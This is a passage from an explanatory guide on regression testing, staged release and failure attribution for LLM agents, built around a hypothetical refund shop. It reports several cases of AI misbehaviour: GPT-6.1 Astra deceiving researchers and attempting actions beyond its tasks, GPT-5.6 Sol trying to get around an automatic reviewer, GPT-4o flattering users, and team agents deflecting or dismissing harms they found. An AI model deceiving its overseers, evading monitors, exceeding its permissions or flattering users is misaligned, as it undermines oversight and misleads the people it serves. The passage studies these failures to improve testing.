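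Before the release, some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users gave good results. OpenAI released the model on the strength of those results and later described this as the wrong call. None of its release evaluations measured sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems. The trial was a particularly poor check because it measured whether users liked the model, and the fault was that the model's answers were too focused on pleasing them. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics look good.

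According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. The resulting fault had nothing to do with testing. The change directed Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic, and the bot began to make claims about violence against white people in South Africa, in replies that anyone on X could see.

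xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but Neowin (2025) reports that the person responsible, whom xAI did not name, had got around it. The company published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, promised stricter controls on who could edit them and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an employee's unapproved prompt change in February, when Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Any controls the company added after February did not prevent the second change.

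A gradual change can last much longer. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175% more often. This seemed harmless, and the company found the cause only months later, after the habit had become more obvious in GPT-5.4. The training for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality had unintentionally rewarded metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the habit then spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt, possibly because OpenAI reused the model's own outputs as training data. By the time the company knew the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it developed the same habit. A more harmful habit could spread between models in the same way.

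### Evaluation blindness

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) defines this kind of problem in general terms. A measurement is blind to a failure if it gives the same values as it would for a healthy system and no other signal reveals the failure. The blindness is *incidental* if a check on the available data could reveal the failure but nobody has set it up, and *structural* if no check on those data could reveal it.

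The word limit in Claude Code is a clear incidental case, since a broader evaluation found the drop. GPT-4o fits the definition less well, because OpenAI overruled a warning from its testers. The Claude Code complaints also fit it less well, because Anthropic had received them but at first couldn't tell them apart from ordinary grumbling. More measurements alone would not have solved either problem.

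Bajaj also sorts failures into six classes: model drift, infrastructure, integration, evaluation, safety and compliance, and operations. Of 36 public incidents, 19 (53%) were "silent", meaning that no alarm went off and people found them through audits, manual review or user complaints. This percentage is unreliable. Bajaj labelled the incidents alone, and a second engineer independently put 20 of them in the same classes but did not check which ones were silent. One of the 36 incidents is the British Post Office's Horizon scandal, which involved faulty accounting software and no AI. All five incidents in the evaluation class are silent by definition, and without them the share falls to 14 of 31, or 45%. Bajaj also presents an unannounced update to GPT-4 in March 2023 as a typical case of model drift, but cites no source for the update.

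Classifying the faults is more useful than counting them, because different classes need different checks. An error-rate alarm can detect an overloaded server, but it would have missed all three of Claude Code's faults.

### Why real faults looked like noise

An average over all traffic would barely have shown Anthropic's misrouting at first. If the misrouting cut the success rate from 90% to 60% for the 0.8% of requests it affected, the overall rate would fall to 89.76%. To detect that fall reliably, a team would need about 250,000 runs from before the change and another 250,000 from after it. If the fault affected 16% of requests, about 700 runs from each period would be enough. When several such faults overlap, users report different symptoms on different days, and an engineer who expects one cause may conclude that the reports contradict each other. Comparing results by server, software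 version and session length can separate the faults, if each trace records those details.

Staff are a weak substitute for customers as testers. Anthropic's staff often used versions with features still under test, and OpenAI moved all its staff to the public setup only after complaints had built up. Even on the same version as customers, staff may not leave a session idle overnight or use the scientific libraries that a customer depends on.

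Companies also have reason to doubt complaints, because people often say a model has got worse when it hasn't. Willison made this point about the 2025 incident, and the Codex investigation found only small faults behind many complaints. Some complaints never get a clear answer. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, users said they had gone back to older models, and one user could not tell whether the problem had been fixed. A reply asked for a session ID, which lets engineers look up what happened.

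The refund shop would get much less help from its users in noticing faults. Programmers work with a coding agent all day and can compare it with last week's, but most customers see one refund decision and have nothing to compare it with. One commenter quoted by InfoQ noted that a drop in quality in an automated pipeline may stay hidden until several tasks later. If the policy agent became slightly stricter, the shop might not notice the few extra complaints about refused claims, because it receives such complaints every week.

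## How is a change tested and released?

Suppose the refund shop's provider offers a new snapshot, and the engineers want to move the policy agent to it. They write a manifest for the candidate, release 50, that differs from release 49 only in the model. If they also rewrote the prompt and quality fell, they wouldn't know which change was responsible. They then test the candidate on fixed tasks, run it on copies of real requests, and let it handle a small share of customers before it replaces release 49.

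### Building a regression set

Each fixed task in the policy agent's regression set contains a customer's message, the relevant order data and refund rules, and the acceptable results. Most of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed had no benchmark, so many teams would have to build such a set from scratch.

The obvious first tests come from past failures. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a small set of tests, covering core workflows and earlier failures, that runs automatically whenever the model, the prompts, the retrieval ranking or much of the document collection changes. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026), a method for specifying and testing company agents, adds a test task for every production incident and keeps it unless the rule behind it changes. For example, the kettle claims that the policy agent refused because of a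 supplier's 14-day rule would become test tasks.

Experts supply test cases for failures that have not happened yet. Song has at least two experts label a sample independently, because persistent disagreement usually means that the rule is ambiguous. If two refund specialists disagree about a claim filed 31 days after a kettle was ordered but 29 days after it was delivered, the shop has to settle the rule before it can test the agent on it. The test set should also include hostile messages and broken tools. For example, when the order database times out, the agent should report that it can't check the order, rather than conclude that no order exists and refuse a valid claim.

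Engineers who adjust a prompt until every test passes may end up with one that works only on those tests. Song therefore reserves some expert-labelled cases for the final check. Once anyone inspects a reserved case to debug a change, that case moves to the ordinary set and a new one replaces it.

The monitoring company Datadog recommends keeping the regression set in proportion to normal traffic, so that the overall score reflects normal use, and building a separate set with enough examples of each important subgroup. To test its own agent, which investigates faults in computer systems, Datadog first tried rerunning live investigations. The environments kept changing and the signals the agent needed had expired, so Datadog switched to a fixed set of labelled investigations that it could repeat offline.

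A test that replays recorded tool results in their original sequence can return the wrong result if the new model makes its calls in a different sequence. For example, if the new model looks up the refund rules before the customer's order, it receives the order when it asked for the rules. Song's test tools avoid this by choosing each result based on the call's arguments.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

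Because an agent's behaviour varies, one run per task is not enough. Two measures summarise repeated trials. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. If the trials are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

If an agent has a 90% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds (pass@5) is 99.999%, and the chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is 59%. Pass@k suits a coding tool whose user can try several answers and keep the one that works. A customer asking for a refund gets only one decision, so the shop should use pass^k. It also has to keep k the same across releases, because pass^k falls as k rises.

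Pass^k comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of agents that talk to users and call tools. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that τ-bench supports using repeated trials when software can check the results, but does not show that a company's own task set predicts how reliable its agent will be in production.

Song recommends three to five trials per task and requires every trial to pass on safety rules. This is still a weak test for rare failures. An agent that takes a forbidden action in 2% of runs of a task will pass all five trials about 90% of the time. Even if 20 safety tasks each pass five trials, the 100 clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 3%.

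### Grading the outcome and the steps

An outcome grader checks the final state of a run. For the cracked kettle, it would check for exactly one refund of £129 on order 5518. A step grader uses the trace to check the steps the agent took.

Grading only the outcome rewards lucky guesses. If most claims are valid, an agent that approves them without looking up the order will usually be right. Outcome grading also misses harm along the way, such as the unsafe operations that came before the repairs in Wang and colleagues' tests. But a grader that requires one exact sequence of steps will fail a good agent that works in a different order.

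Song's compromise is to check that the agent gathered the required evidence, stayed within its limits and reached any acceptable outcome. The order of steps counts only where a rule depends on it, such as verifying a customer's identity before opening their record. Song also separates needless escalations from justified ones, because otherwise an agent could pass every safety test by sending all its cases to a person.

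### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

Suppose release 49 passes 90% of tasks, and release 50 breaks 5% of the tasks and fixes 2%, so it passes 87%. Detecting that fall with separate runs takes about 1,770 runs of each version. Some testing tools compare versions this way. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes one of them, agentrial, as using a test for two independent groups.

Running both versions on the same tasks takes far fewer. Write b for the share of tasks that break and c for the share that the new version fixes. The number of tasks needed is

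n = [z₁√(b + c) + z₂√(b + c − (b − c)²)]² / (b − c)².

With z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 0.84, as before, this gives

n = (1.96 × 0.2646 + 0.84 × 0.2629)² / 0.03² ≈ 610.

So the shop needs about 610 tasks, or 1,220 runs in all, compared with 3,540 runs for two separate groups. Tasks on which both versions pass or both fail give no evidence about which version is better, so ignoring them reduces the number of runs needed.

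The usual test for such data is McNemar's test. If 31 of the 610 tasks broke and 12 improved, its statistic is

χ² = (|31 − 12| − 1)² / (31 + 12) ≈ 7.5.

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If the versions were equally good, each changed result would be as likely to be a fix as a break, so 31 of one kind out of 43 would be as surprising as 31 heads in 43 coin tosses. *AgentDevel* (2026) describes a pipeline that produces one candidate at a time, compares the tasks that broke with those that improved, and uses that comparison to decide whether to promote or discard the candidate.

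Random variation weakens the method because some tasks break and others improve by chance. If this adds 5% of tasks to each group, the shop needs about 1,480 tasks instead of 610. Running each task several times and comparing its average success rate reduces this noise, but the extra runs cost money.

### A steady average with new safety failures

Here is an invented result for a set of 600 tasks.

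| Group | Tasks | Release 49 passed | Release 50 passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary claims | 560 | 504 | 510 |
| Claims that need a person's approval | 40 | 40 | 34 |
| All | 600 | 544 (90.7%) | 544 (90.7%) |

The overall score is identical, but release 50 skipped a required approval in six cases. In a similar invented example from Song, a prompt edit to a moderation agent cuts needless escalations from 10 to 3 and raises the total score, but also causes the agent to publish three reviews that contain personal data. Song reports seeing this pattern repeatedly in practice.

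Reporting each group separately shows the problem, but a significance test is the wrong way to decide about a safety group. If five of the 40 approval tasks had broken and none had improved, the exact form of McNemar's test would give p = 0.0625, and a team that blocked releases only when p < 0.05 would release the new version. Song instead blocks a release after a single safety failure in any trial. Abbas and colleagues reach a similar position using economics. They subtract the expected cost of ordinary errors from a system's value, but set a fixed limit on the probability of severe harms, and no gain elsewhere can justify exceeding it.

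There is some evidence that such gates work, but all of it is small-scale. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) planted faults in a support-ticket system and tested each on samples of 60 tickets. Removing the safety instructions lowered policy compliance by 97 percentage points on one dataset and 93 on another, a drop almost any test would catch. A subtler fault in ticket routing lowered compliance by only 8 and 2 points, and the gate blocked that version too. But 2 points is about one ticket in 60, so a gate that sensitive would probably also block harmless changes. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) recorded 38 runs over four weeks. Its simulated customer conversations revealed invented product features, forgotten context and unsupported claims that ordinary software tests had missed.

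### "Test Before You Deploy"

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) apply these ideas to provider updates in *Test Before You Deploy*. They argue that a deployer should treat a model like any other outside software it depends on and adopt a new version only after its own checks. In their framework, *production contracts* set measurable requirements, *risk-category suites* group the tests by what could go wrong, and *compatibility gates* compare each group's results with its requirements and start a review if any fall short. In their example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, produce correctly formatted JSON (a standard data format) every time, and write no code that fails a security check.

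A gate can block an update only if the deployer can refuse it. The shop can stay on release 49 as long as the provider still serves the model snapshot that release uses. After a silent update, the old behaviour is gone, so if a check fails, the shop can only change its prompt, workflow or model.

To try out the framework, the researchers wrote 25 prompts about authentication, data validation and structured output, and ran each one three to five times on seven Claude models. Structured output varied more between models than security and database code, which stayed fairly stable. For example, Opus 4.5 wrapped its results in extra data, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of the requested Python. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suggest the provider may have changed its infrastructure without announcing it.

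With so few runs, chance could also explain that failure. The researchers entered the prompts by hand in Claude's web interface, which gave them no control over settings and no fixed version identifiers. They conclude that tests by category can reveal regressions that overall scores miss. This is plausible, but they report no overall scores for comparison. They describe the study as exploratory and say they chose their thresholds by intuition. The study shows that a small team can carry out the procedure, but not how many bad updates the procedure would stop.

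### Shadow running

Fixed tasks can't cover everything customers write. In *shadow running*, the harness also sends each real request to the new version and records what it would have done, but doesn't act on it. The customer deals only with release 49. The new version needs a dummy payment tool and its own copy of memory. If it runs at a different provider, the shop also has to check that it may send customers' data there.

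For the policy agent, comparing two versions on a recorded conversation works well as long as both take the same steps. Suppose release 49 approved the refund, but release 50 asks for a photograph of the kettle. The customer never sees the question, so nobody can know whether she would have sent a photograph, complained or given up. The rest of the recording therefore can't show how release 50 would have handled the case. If the versions have a 5% chance of diverging at each of eight steps, about 66% of runs stay comparable to the end.

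An engineer could test a change by having another model play the customer. But Song warns that simulators and graders can share the same blind spots, and therefore wants a trial with real customers to confirm any improvement found in simulation.

### Canary release and rollback

A *canary release* sends a small share of real traffic to the new version before it receives the rest. Datadog tests its own code deployments this way, and the rollout halts automatically if monitoring detects a problem. The shop might use the following plan.

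| Share of customers | Minimum time | Who approves refunds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3 days | A person, for every refund |
| 10% | 7 days | A person, above £50 |
| 50% | 7 days | A person, above £100 |
| 100% | From then on | A person, above £100 |

The shop should assign each customer, rather than each request, to a version, so that someone who writes twice gets the same one. It should also compare the two groups over the same days, because last week's customers may have had different complaints.

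If the shop handles 2,000 requests a day, the first stage covers about 60. Suppose release 50 mishandles one request in 200. The chance that at least one such error occurs is 26% in the first stage and 99.9% over the 1,400 requests of the second. The first stage is therefore useful mainly for catching frequent faults while few customers are exposed, and a clean result there is only weak evidence that rare errors are absent.

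The team should write its rollback rule before the canary begins, when nobody has a reason to explain away bad results. The rule might require an immediate return to release 49 after one payment to the wrong customer, and use a sequential test to detect slower declines in quality. Someone on duty at night needs the authority to act on it. The choice of measures matters as much as the rule. OpenAI's small trial of GPT-4o gave good results despite the model's sycophancy, because users liked the flattery.

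### Experiments on live customers

Unlike a canary, which is meant to limit harm, a live experiment is meant to find out which version is better, so it usually gives each version a large, randomly chosen group of customers. It also shows how customers respond, which shadow running does not. In November 2026 Datadog added a feature for comparing agent versions on production traffic, according to InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026).

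Most of those customers won't know they are part of a test. That hardly matters if the versions differ in how politely they confirm a refund, but it matters a good deal if one may wrongly refuse valid claims, since some customers will accept the refusal. Abbas and colleagues argue that a company may reasonably give some requests faster or more convenient service than others, but not safer service. By that standard, the shop should test two versions on customers only if both have passed its safety tests.

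Irreversible actions, such as refunds, need a further restriction. The shop can have both versions draft refunds for a person to approve, then compare how often the approver changes each version's drafts. This makes both versions look somewhat better than they are, because people tend to rely too heavily on automated suggestions. Abbas and colleagues cite evidence that experts do so too.

The two versions need separate memory stores, because otherwise each will read notes that the other wrote. A one-week experiment will also miss results that arrive late, such as a disputed payment that the shop learns of a month later.

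### Sessions that outlast a release

A refund conversation may stay open for a week while the customer looks for a photograph. The simplest policy is to let each session finish on the release where it started and send only new sessions to release 50. Song's records link every run to one release manifest, and this policy keeps that link accurate. The shop then has to run two releases side by side, so it needs a deadline for moving or closing the remaining sessions.

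When a session switches models partway through, the new model has to continue a conversation and a half-finished plan that another model produced. Tests that always start with an empty context won't cover this. Anthropic's tests similarly missed a bug that appeared only in sessions left idle for an hour. The regression set should therefore include sessions that began under release 49 and resume under release 50.

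A good time to move the agent to release 50 is while it waits for a person's approval, because the harness has saved its state and no tool call is running. The approval should apply only to the exact refund the employee saw. If release 50 calculates a different amount, the agent has to request approval again. A retried payment also needs an *idempotency key*, a unique ID that lets the payment company recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice.

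If release 49 turns out to be dangerous, the shop has to stop its sessions before they finish and hand the customers to staff.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Providers test their models before deployers see them, and those tests can stop a release. In late September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and attempted actions beyond its assigned tasks. People had expected it to improve on GPT-6 Astra mainly in working without human help, where such behaviour does the most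 damage.

For GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, OpenAI had introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it tested new protections. It also compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulated deployment on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, Astra triggered about half as many high-severity warnings as Sol and never tried to get around an automatic reviewer, while Sol tried to in 5% of cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

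The decision on GPT-6.1 contrasts with OpenAI's decision in April 2025 to override its testers' doubts about GPT-4o. But a provider's tests don't cover the shop's refund rules, so a model that passes them can still fail the shop's own tests. The shop could also base tests on the reported failures, for example by giving the payment agent a tool it doesn't need and checking whether the agent uses it.

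### When waiting does more harm

The rollout plan above takes at least 17 days. If release 49 wrongly refuses 3% of requests and release 50 would fix this, every week of delay means about 420 more wrong refusals. Those customers can appeal, but a payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover. The shop could reasonably accept a slower rollout if the new version might send money to the wrong people, and a faster one if it can only draft replies.

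Strict gates can also keep faults in place by blocking fixes. Song's method for automatically revising prompts keeps a candidate only if it does at least as well as the old version in every group of tasks and better in at least one. But scores vary by chance. If a candidate exactly as good as the old version has a 60% chance of scoring at least as well in any one group, it has only a 0.6% chance of doing so in all of ten independent groups. An absolute rule makes sense for forbidden actions, but tests of ordinary quality should allow a margin for chance.

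Longer testing doesn't help much if the tests are too narrow, as they were for the word limit in Claude Code. For urgent fixes, Song's method includes a quicker check that runs 5–15% of the tasks, including every safety task and every previously fixed failure.

The shop can often reduce the harm before the new release is ready. If it immediately starts sending every refusal to a person, customers stop losing valid claims while the engineers finish their tests. This works only while the staff can keep up, and the shop may have to switch models before the tests are finished if the provider is retiring the old one.

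## What changes when many agents work together?

Errors compound across a sequence of agents as they do across the steps of one agent's task. The refund shop might divide its service among five agents: one reads the message, one applies the refund rules, one checks for fraud, one makes the payment and one writes the reply. If each agent succeeds on 98% of requests and their failures are independent, the service succeeds on 90.4% (0.98⁵). If a new prompt lowers one agent's success rate to 95%, the service's rate falls to 87.6% (0.98⁴ × 0.95). For the service to reach 98%, each agent would need a success rate of about 99.6%.

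### Why failures are rarely independent

Agents that run on the same model may misread the same unusual messages. In a chain of five agents that each fail on 2% of requests, the service succeeds 98% of the time if all five fail on the same requests, about 90.4% if their failures are independent, and 90% if no two fail on the same request. Independence is therefore close to the worst case for a chain, provided that each agent really does succeed 98% of the time.

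Shared mistakes do more damage when one agent checks another. If the policy agent is wrong on 2% of requests and a checker misses one in ten of those errors, 0.2% of requests end in an uncaught error. But if the checker shares the policy agent's misunderstandings and misses six in ten, 1.2% of requests do.

The 98% may also be too high because tests of a single agent usually give it good input, while in the live service it receives whatever the previous agent produced. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline whose later stages gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier stages had found any real evidence. It also describes agents that criticised each other's answers until a correct minority view disappeared. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies errors that emerge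 through such discussion. It covers only failed runs, so it can't show how often discussion corrects a mistake.

For these reasons, the shop can't calculate the service's success rate from five separate tests. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a new model version can fundamentally change how a multi-agent system behaves, and recommends retesting any updated agent. The shop should also retest the whole chain. Siddharth and colleagues scored each agent in IBM's system on its own benchmark, but found some defects only when they tested prompts, parsers and serving software together.

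Test sets for a whole system can also include very few cases for the riskiest agent. In the same IBM dataset, 289 of the 351 requests are for the schema mapping agent and only 3 are for the trace-pruning agent, which can change data. A coordinator that misrouted only those 3 requests would still route 99% of requests correctly.

### Thirty-two versions of one service

If each of the five agents has an old and a new version live, a request can pass through any of 32 combinations (2⁵). If each agent independently sends 10% of requests to its new version, 59% of requests pass through only old versions. Nearly all the rest pass through a mix of old and new versions that the shop has probably never tested.

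The shop can avoid this by releasing all five agents as one system. A release manifest lists the version of every agent. The first agent's harness attaches the release number to the request, and each later harness selects the matching version. A canary release then compares two systems instead of 32. The drawback is that a one-line change to one prompt creates a new release of all five agents.

Separate teams may also keep their agents in separate code repositories. When these agents depend on each other, IBM's deployment documentation allows updates to reach production only through an automated pipeline, so that nobody updates one agent by hand.

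Some systems don't have a fixed list of agents. Wang and colleagues describe frameworks, such as Hermes, that build subagents for each request from the skills and tools available. A manifest can pin the skills, the tools and the prompt that controls how subagents are built, but only the trace can show which subagents a run created.

When agents can't all be updated at the same time, their messages need compatibility rules. Adding an optional field is usually safe if receivers ignore fields they don't recognise. Removing a field, renaming it or making it compulsory can break an older agent. Changing a field's meaning is worse, because the message still passes a format check. If the policy agent starts to give the amount in pence and the payment agent still reads pounds, a £129 refund becomes £12,900.

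Renaming a field safely takes three releases. In the first, the payment agent starts accepting both "reason" and "refund reason code". In the second, the policy agent starts sending the new field. In the third, after all the old sessions have ended, the payment agent stops accepting the old one. Changes to a tool's schema can follow the same order. Ordinary code should check every message, since a model that receives an incomplete one may guess the missing value. But code can't check free text in the same way. If the policy agent starts to write "probably qualifies" instead of "qualifies", the shop has to test the two agents together to find out what the payment agent will do.

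### Tools and agents that belong to others

An outside tool can change at several levels. Siddharth and colleagues note that the July 2026 revision of MCP, the protocol that connects models to tools, made its core stateless, so a server no longer has to store a session between calls, and moved some functions into optional extensions. The shop's harness and the tool's server therefore have to match on the protocol revision, the extensions and the tool's schema.

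Some platforms let deployers pin a set of tools to one version. In a July post, Microsoft (2026) shows an MCP address that includes the version number of its tool collection. Pinning the tools doesn't necessarily freeze the services behind them, which may still return different data. If a server has no version numbers, the shop's harness can compare the current tool descriptions with a saved copy and stop risky calls when they differ.

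Other organisations' agents are harder to control. Under the A2A protocol, each agent publishes a card that describes its skills and how to reach it, but its owner could change the underlying model without editing the card. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that act for different parties and keep their own private information. Some of the failures it lists can't arise among agents that share a workspace, and an action that serves one party can fail another. For example, a courier's agent might withhold a delivery photograph to protect the courier, which would lead the shop to refuse a valid refund. The shop can log its request and the answer, but not the courier's reasons. The shop would need a contract that requires the courier to give notice of changes and provide a test version of its agent.

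### Microsoft's order of release

Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production*, an October 2026 post, describes how to make sure users get the version a team tested. Its example is a company assistant in which a coordinator delegates questions to specialist agents, with separate deployments in several regions. On Microsoft's Foundry platform, each agent has its own address, and a version can't be changed once it is created. Even a single prompt edit creates a new version, according to Microsoft's configuration guide, and by default all traffic goes to the newest one.

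The order of the steps therefore matters:

1. Pin the address to the version that now serves users.
2. Create the candidate and record its exact version number.
3. Test that version.
4. After a person approves it, point the address to the recorded number.
5. In each region, check the version being served, its settings, its access rights, and the models and tools available there.

If a team creates the candidate before pinning the old version, users get the untested candidate immediately. If it promotes "latest" after testing, it may release a newer version that a colleague created in the meantime.

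A deployment can also succeed technically but release the wrong version. *The deployment succeeded, but I deployed the wrong agent* (El Bruno, 2026) describes an agent that was active, reachable and free of errors. When El Bruno asked it who it was, it answered that it was ChatGPT instead of giving the identity in its source code, because he had deployed the wrong revision. A test question whose answer depends on the new version would reveal this mistake.

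With five agents, the fourth step means changing five addresses, or fifteen if the shop runs in three regions. Customers who write while the addresses are being changed get a mixture of versions, so the shop should either pause new requests or make sure that neighbouring versions are compatible. Microsoft bases its advice on several production systems, so its post is evidence of how experienced teams work. However, the post gives no failure rates, so readers can't tell from it how many faults the method prevents.

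Microsoft's documents differ on whether Foundry can also run a canary release. In May, Microsoft (2026) advertised splitting traffic between versions of hosted agents, but according to the configuration guide, only one version can be active at a time. Deployers should check whether Foundry supports traffic splitting for their type of agent.

### How multi-agent systems fail

The most widely used classification of these failures is MAST, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. They examined seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks with six expert annotators, and identified 14 types of failure in three groups. The first group is flaws in the system's design, such as unclear roles. The second is misalignment between agents, such as one withholding information another needs. The third is poor verification of the result.

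Annotators reached an agreement of κ = 0.88, where Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of judgements on which the raters agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If chance would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.88 means the raters agreed 94% of the time. That kappa is high, but the researchers reached it by repeatedly refining the definitions. It shows that trained people can apply the categories consistently, but a failure may still have more than one cause. The sample consists of research frameworks on test tasks, so a company's refund service may have a quite different mix of failures.

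Faulty multi-agent runs, like single-agent ones, often finish without any error signal, according to *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems. Different models also failed in different ways, so a team that changes models may need new alerts. When several models judged why a run had failed, they sometimes disagreed even when given the same evidence and definitions.

### Finding the agent and the step

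*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can find the source of a failure from the log. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm that builds a team for each question generated all but one of these systems, and the other was Magentic-One, a hand-designed system of five agents.

The researchers labelled the earliest step in each failure that, if corrected, would have led to success. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels, or 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15–30% of their first labels and settled those by discussion. The labels are expert judgements about what would have happened, and some are debatable.

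The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. On the hand-designed system, the best accuracy for steps was 8.8%.

Results have improved a lot since then. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that its method, with Claude Opus 5, found the right step in 55.2% of failures in the generated systems and 29.3% in the hand-designed one. It named the right agent in 71.2% and 63.8%, respectively. Better models explain much of the progress on the hand-designed system, where Opus 5 found the right step in 25.9% of failures just by reading the log one step at a time. The new method found the right step in only two more of that system's 58 failures.

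Finding the approximate location of a failure can still save an engineer time. In tests by *DeFA* (2026), a simple method that reads a run step by step found the exact step responsible for a failure in 27.2% of cases, but came within three steps in 60.9%. *CoLFA* (2026) uses the handoffs between agents to decide which steps to examine, which is another reason to log those handoffs. The difficulty seems to come mainly from the interaction between agents. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left single-agent runs out of its tests because models already attribute almost all of those failures correctly.

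Scores also depend on how researchers build the test. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that a program can sometimes guess the right step from its position alone. If 20% of the labelled errors were at step two, a program that always answered "step two" would score 20% without reading anything. Labels are less uncertain in a newer dataset, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's creators inserted an error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed, which produced 12,326 failures with known causes. But real failures can have several causes, and an inserted error may be easier to spot than a natural one. For now, the shop could use attribution to decide which spans an engineer reads first, but shouldn't use it to automatically rewrite the prompt of whichever agent it identifies as the cause.

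### Aligning AI Teams

A team can also fail because nobody checks the whole result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents that ran on the same model. In the main test, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because among the 100 test patients, treating 27 of the 28 with sepsis and nobody else would cost an average of $1,445. The share of cases caught therefore showed how far the agents had put safety before cost.

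Each team had a manager, who divided the work into eight parts, and eight coders, who could not message each other. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, the gap was 3 points with Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 with the other models. A deployer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's result on another task.

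The researchers then tried changes to the team. A *safety lead* was a coder responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to edit any file. A *safety document* was a specification the manager wrote before dividing the work. The table shows the average gain in safety score over the unmodified team, in percentage points.

| Change | Sepsis | Recommender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
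| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Both | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The gains from group chat on sepsis and from the safety lead on the recommender were not statistically significant. Having agents review each other's work was also unreliable, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Combining the lead with the document worked most consistently. On a different kind of task, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead also raised the Opus 4.1 team's ethics score above the single agent's.

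To find out why teams did worse, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, discover harm or fix the harm they discovered. Some said that another agent should fix it, and others argued that it didn't need fixing. These differences accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams on sepsis, but only 16% on the recommender, which was not significant. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, so we can't conclude, even for sepsis, that they caused the gap. The safety document seems to work differently, since it barely changed how often agents tested. It probably made each coder more cautious.

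All five models were Claude models, and the impossible goals forced a trade-off that many real tasks don't have. The coders' behaviour is also partly sensible, because an agent that edits other agents' work without permission can cause harm. Appointing a safety lead solves this by explicitly giving one agent that permission.

An operator could look for the same pattern in its own logs.

| Behaviour | What to log | Measure |
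| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests the whole result | Tool call that ran the check, and its output | Share of runs with a check |
| Discovers harm | The finding and its evidence | Share of runs with a finding |
| Fixes it | The change and a new check, both linked to the finding | Share of findings fixed |
| Deflects | The agent named as responsible, and whether it acted | Share of findings passed on and dropped |
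| Rationalises | The reason for leaving the harm in place | Share of findings dismissed |
| Ignores it | How each finding was closed | Share of findings with no response |

In the study, an agent that only read a colleague's report had not tested anything. By the same standard, the payment agent's statement that the policy agent "has checked" a claim should not count as a check. The number of findings falls when the service improves, but also when agents stop looking. The shop can tell which has happened by regularly planting faults in a test copy, such as a refund for the wrong order, and counting how many the agents find and fix.

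### Drift through shared memory and long interaction

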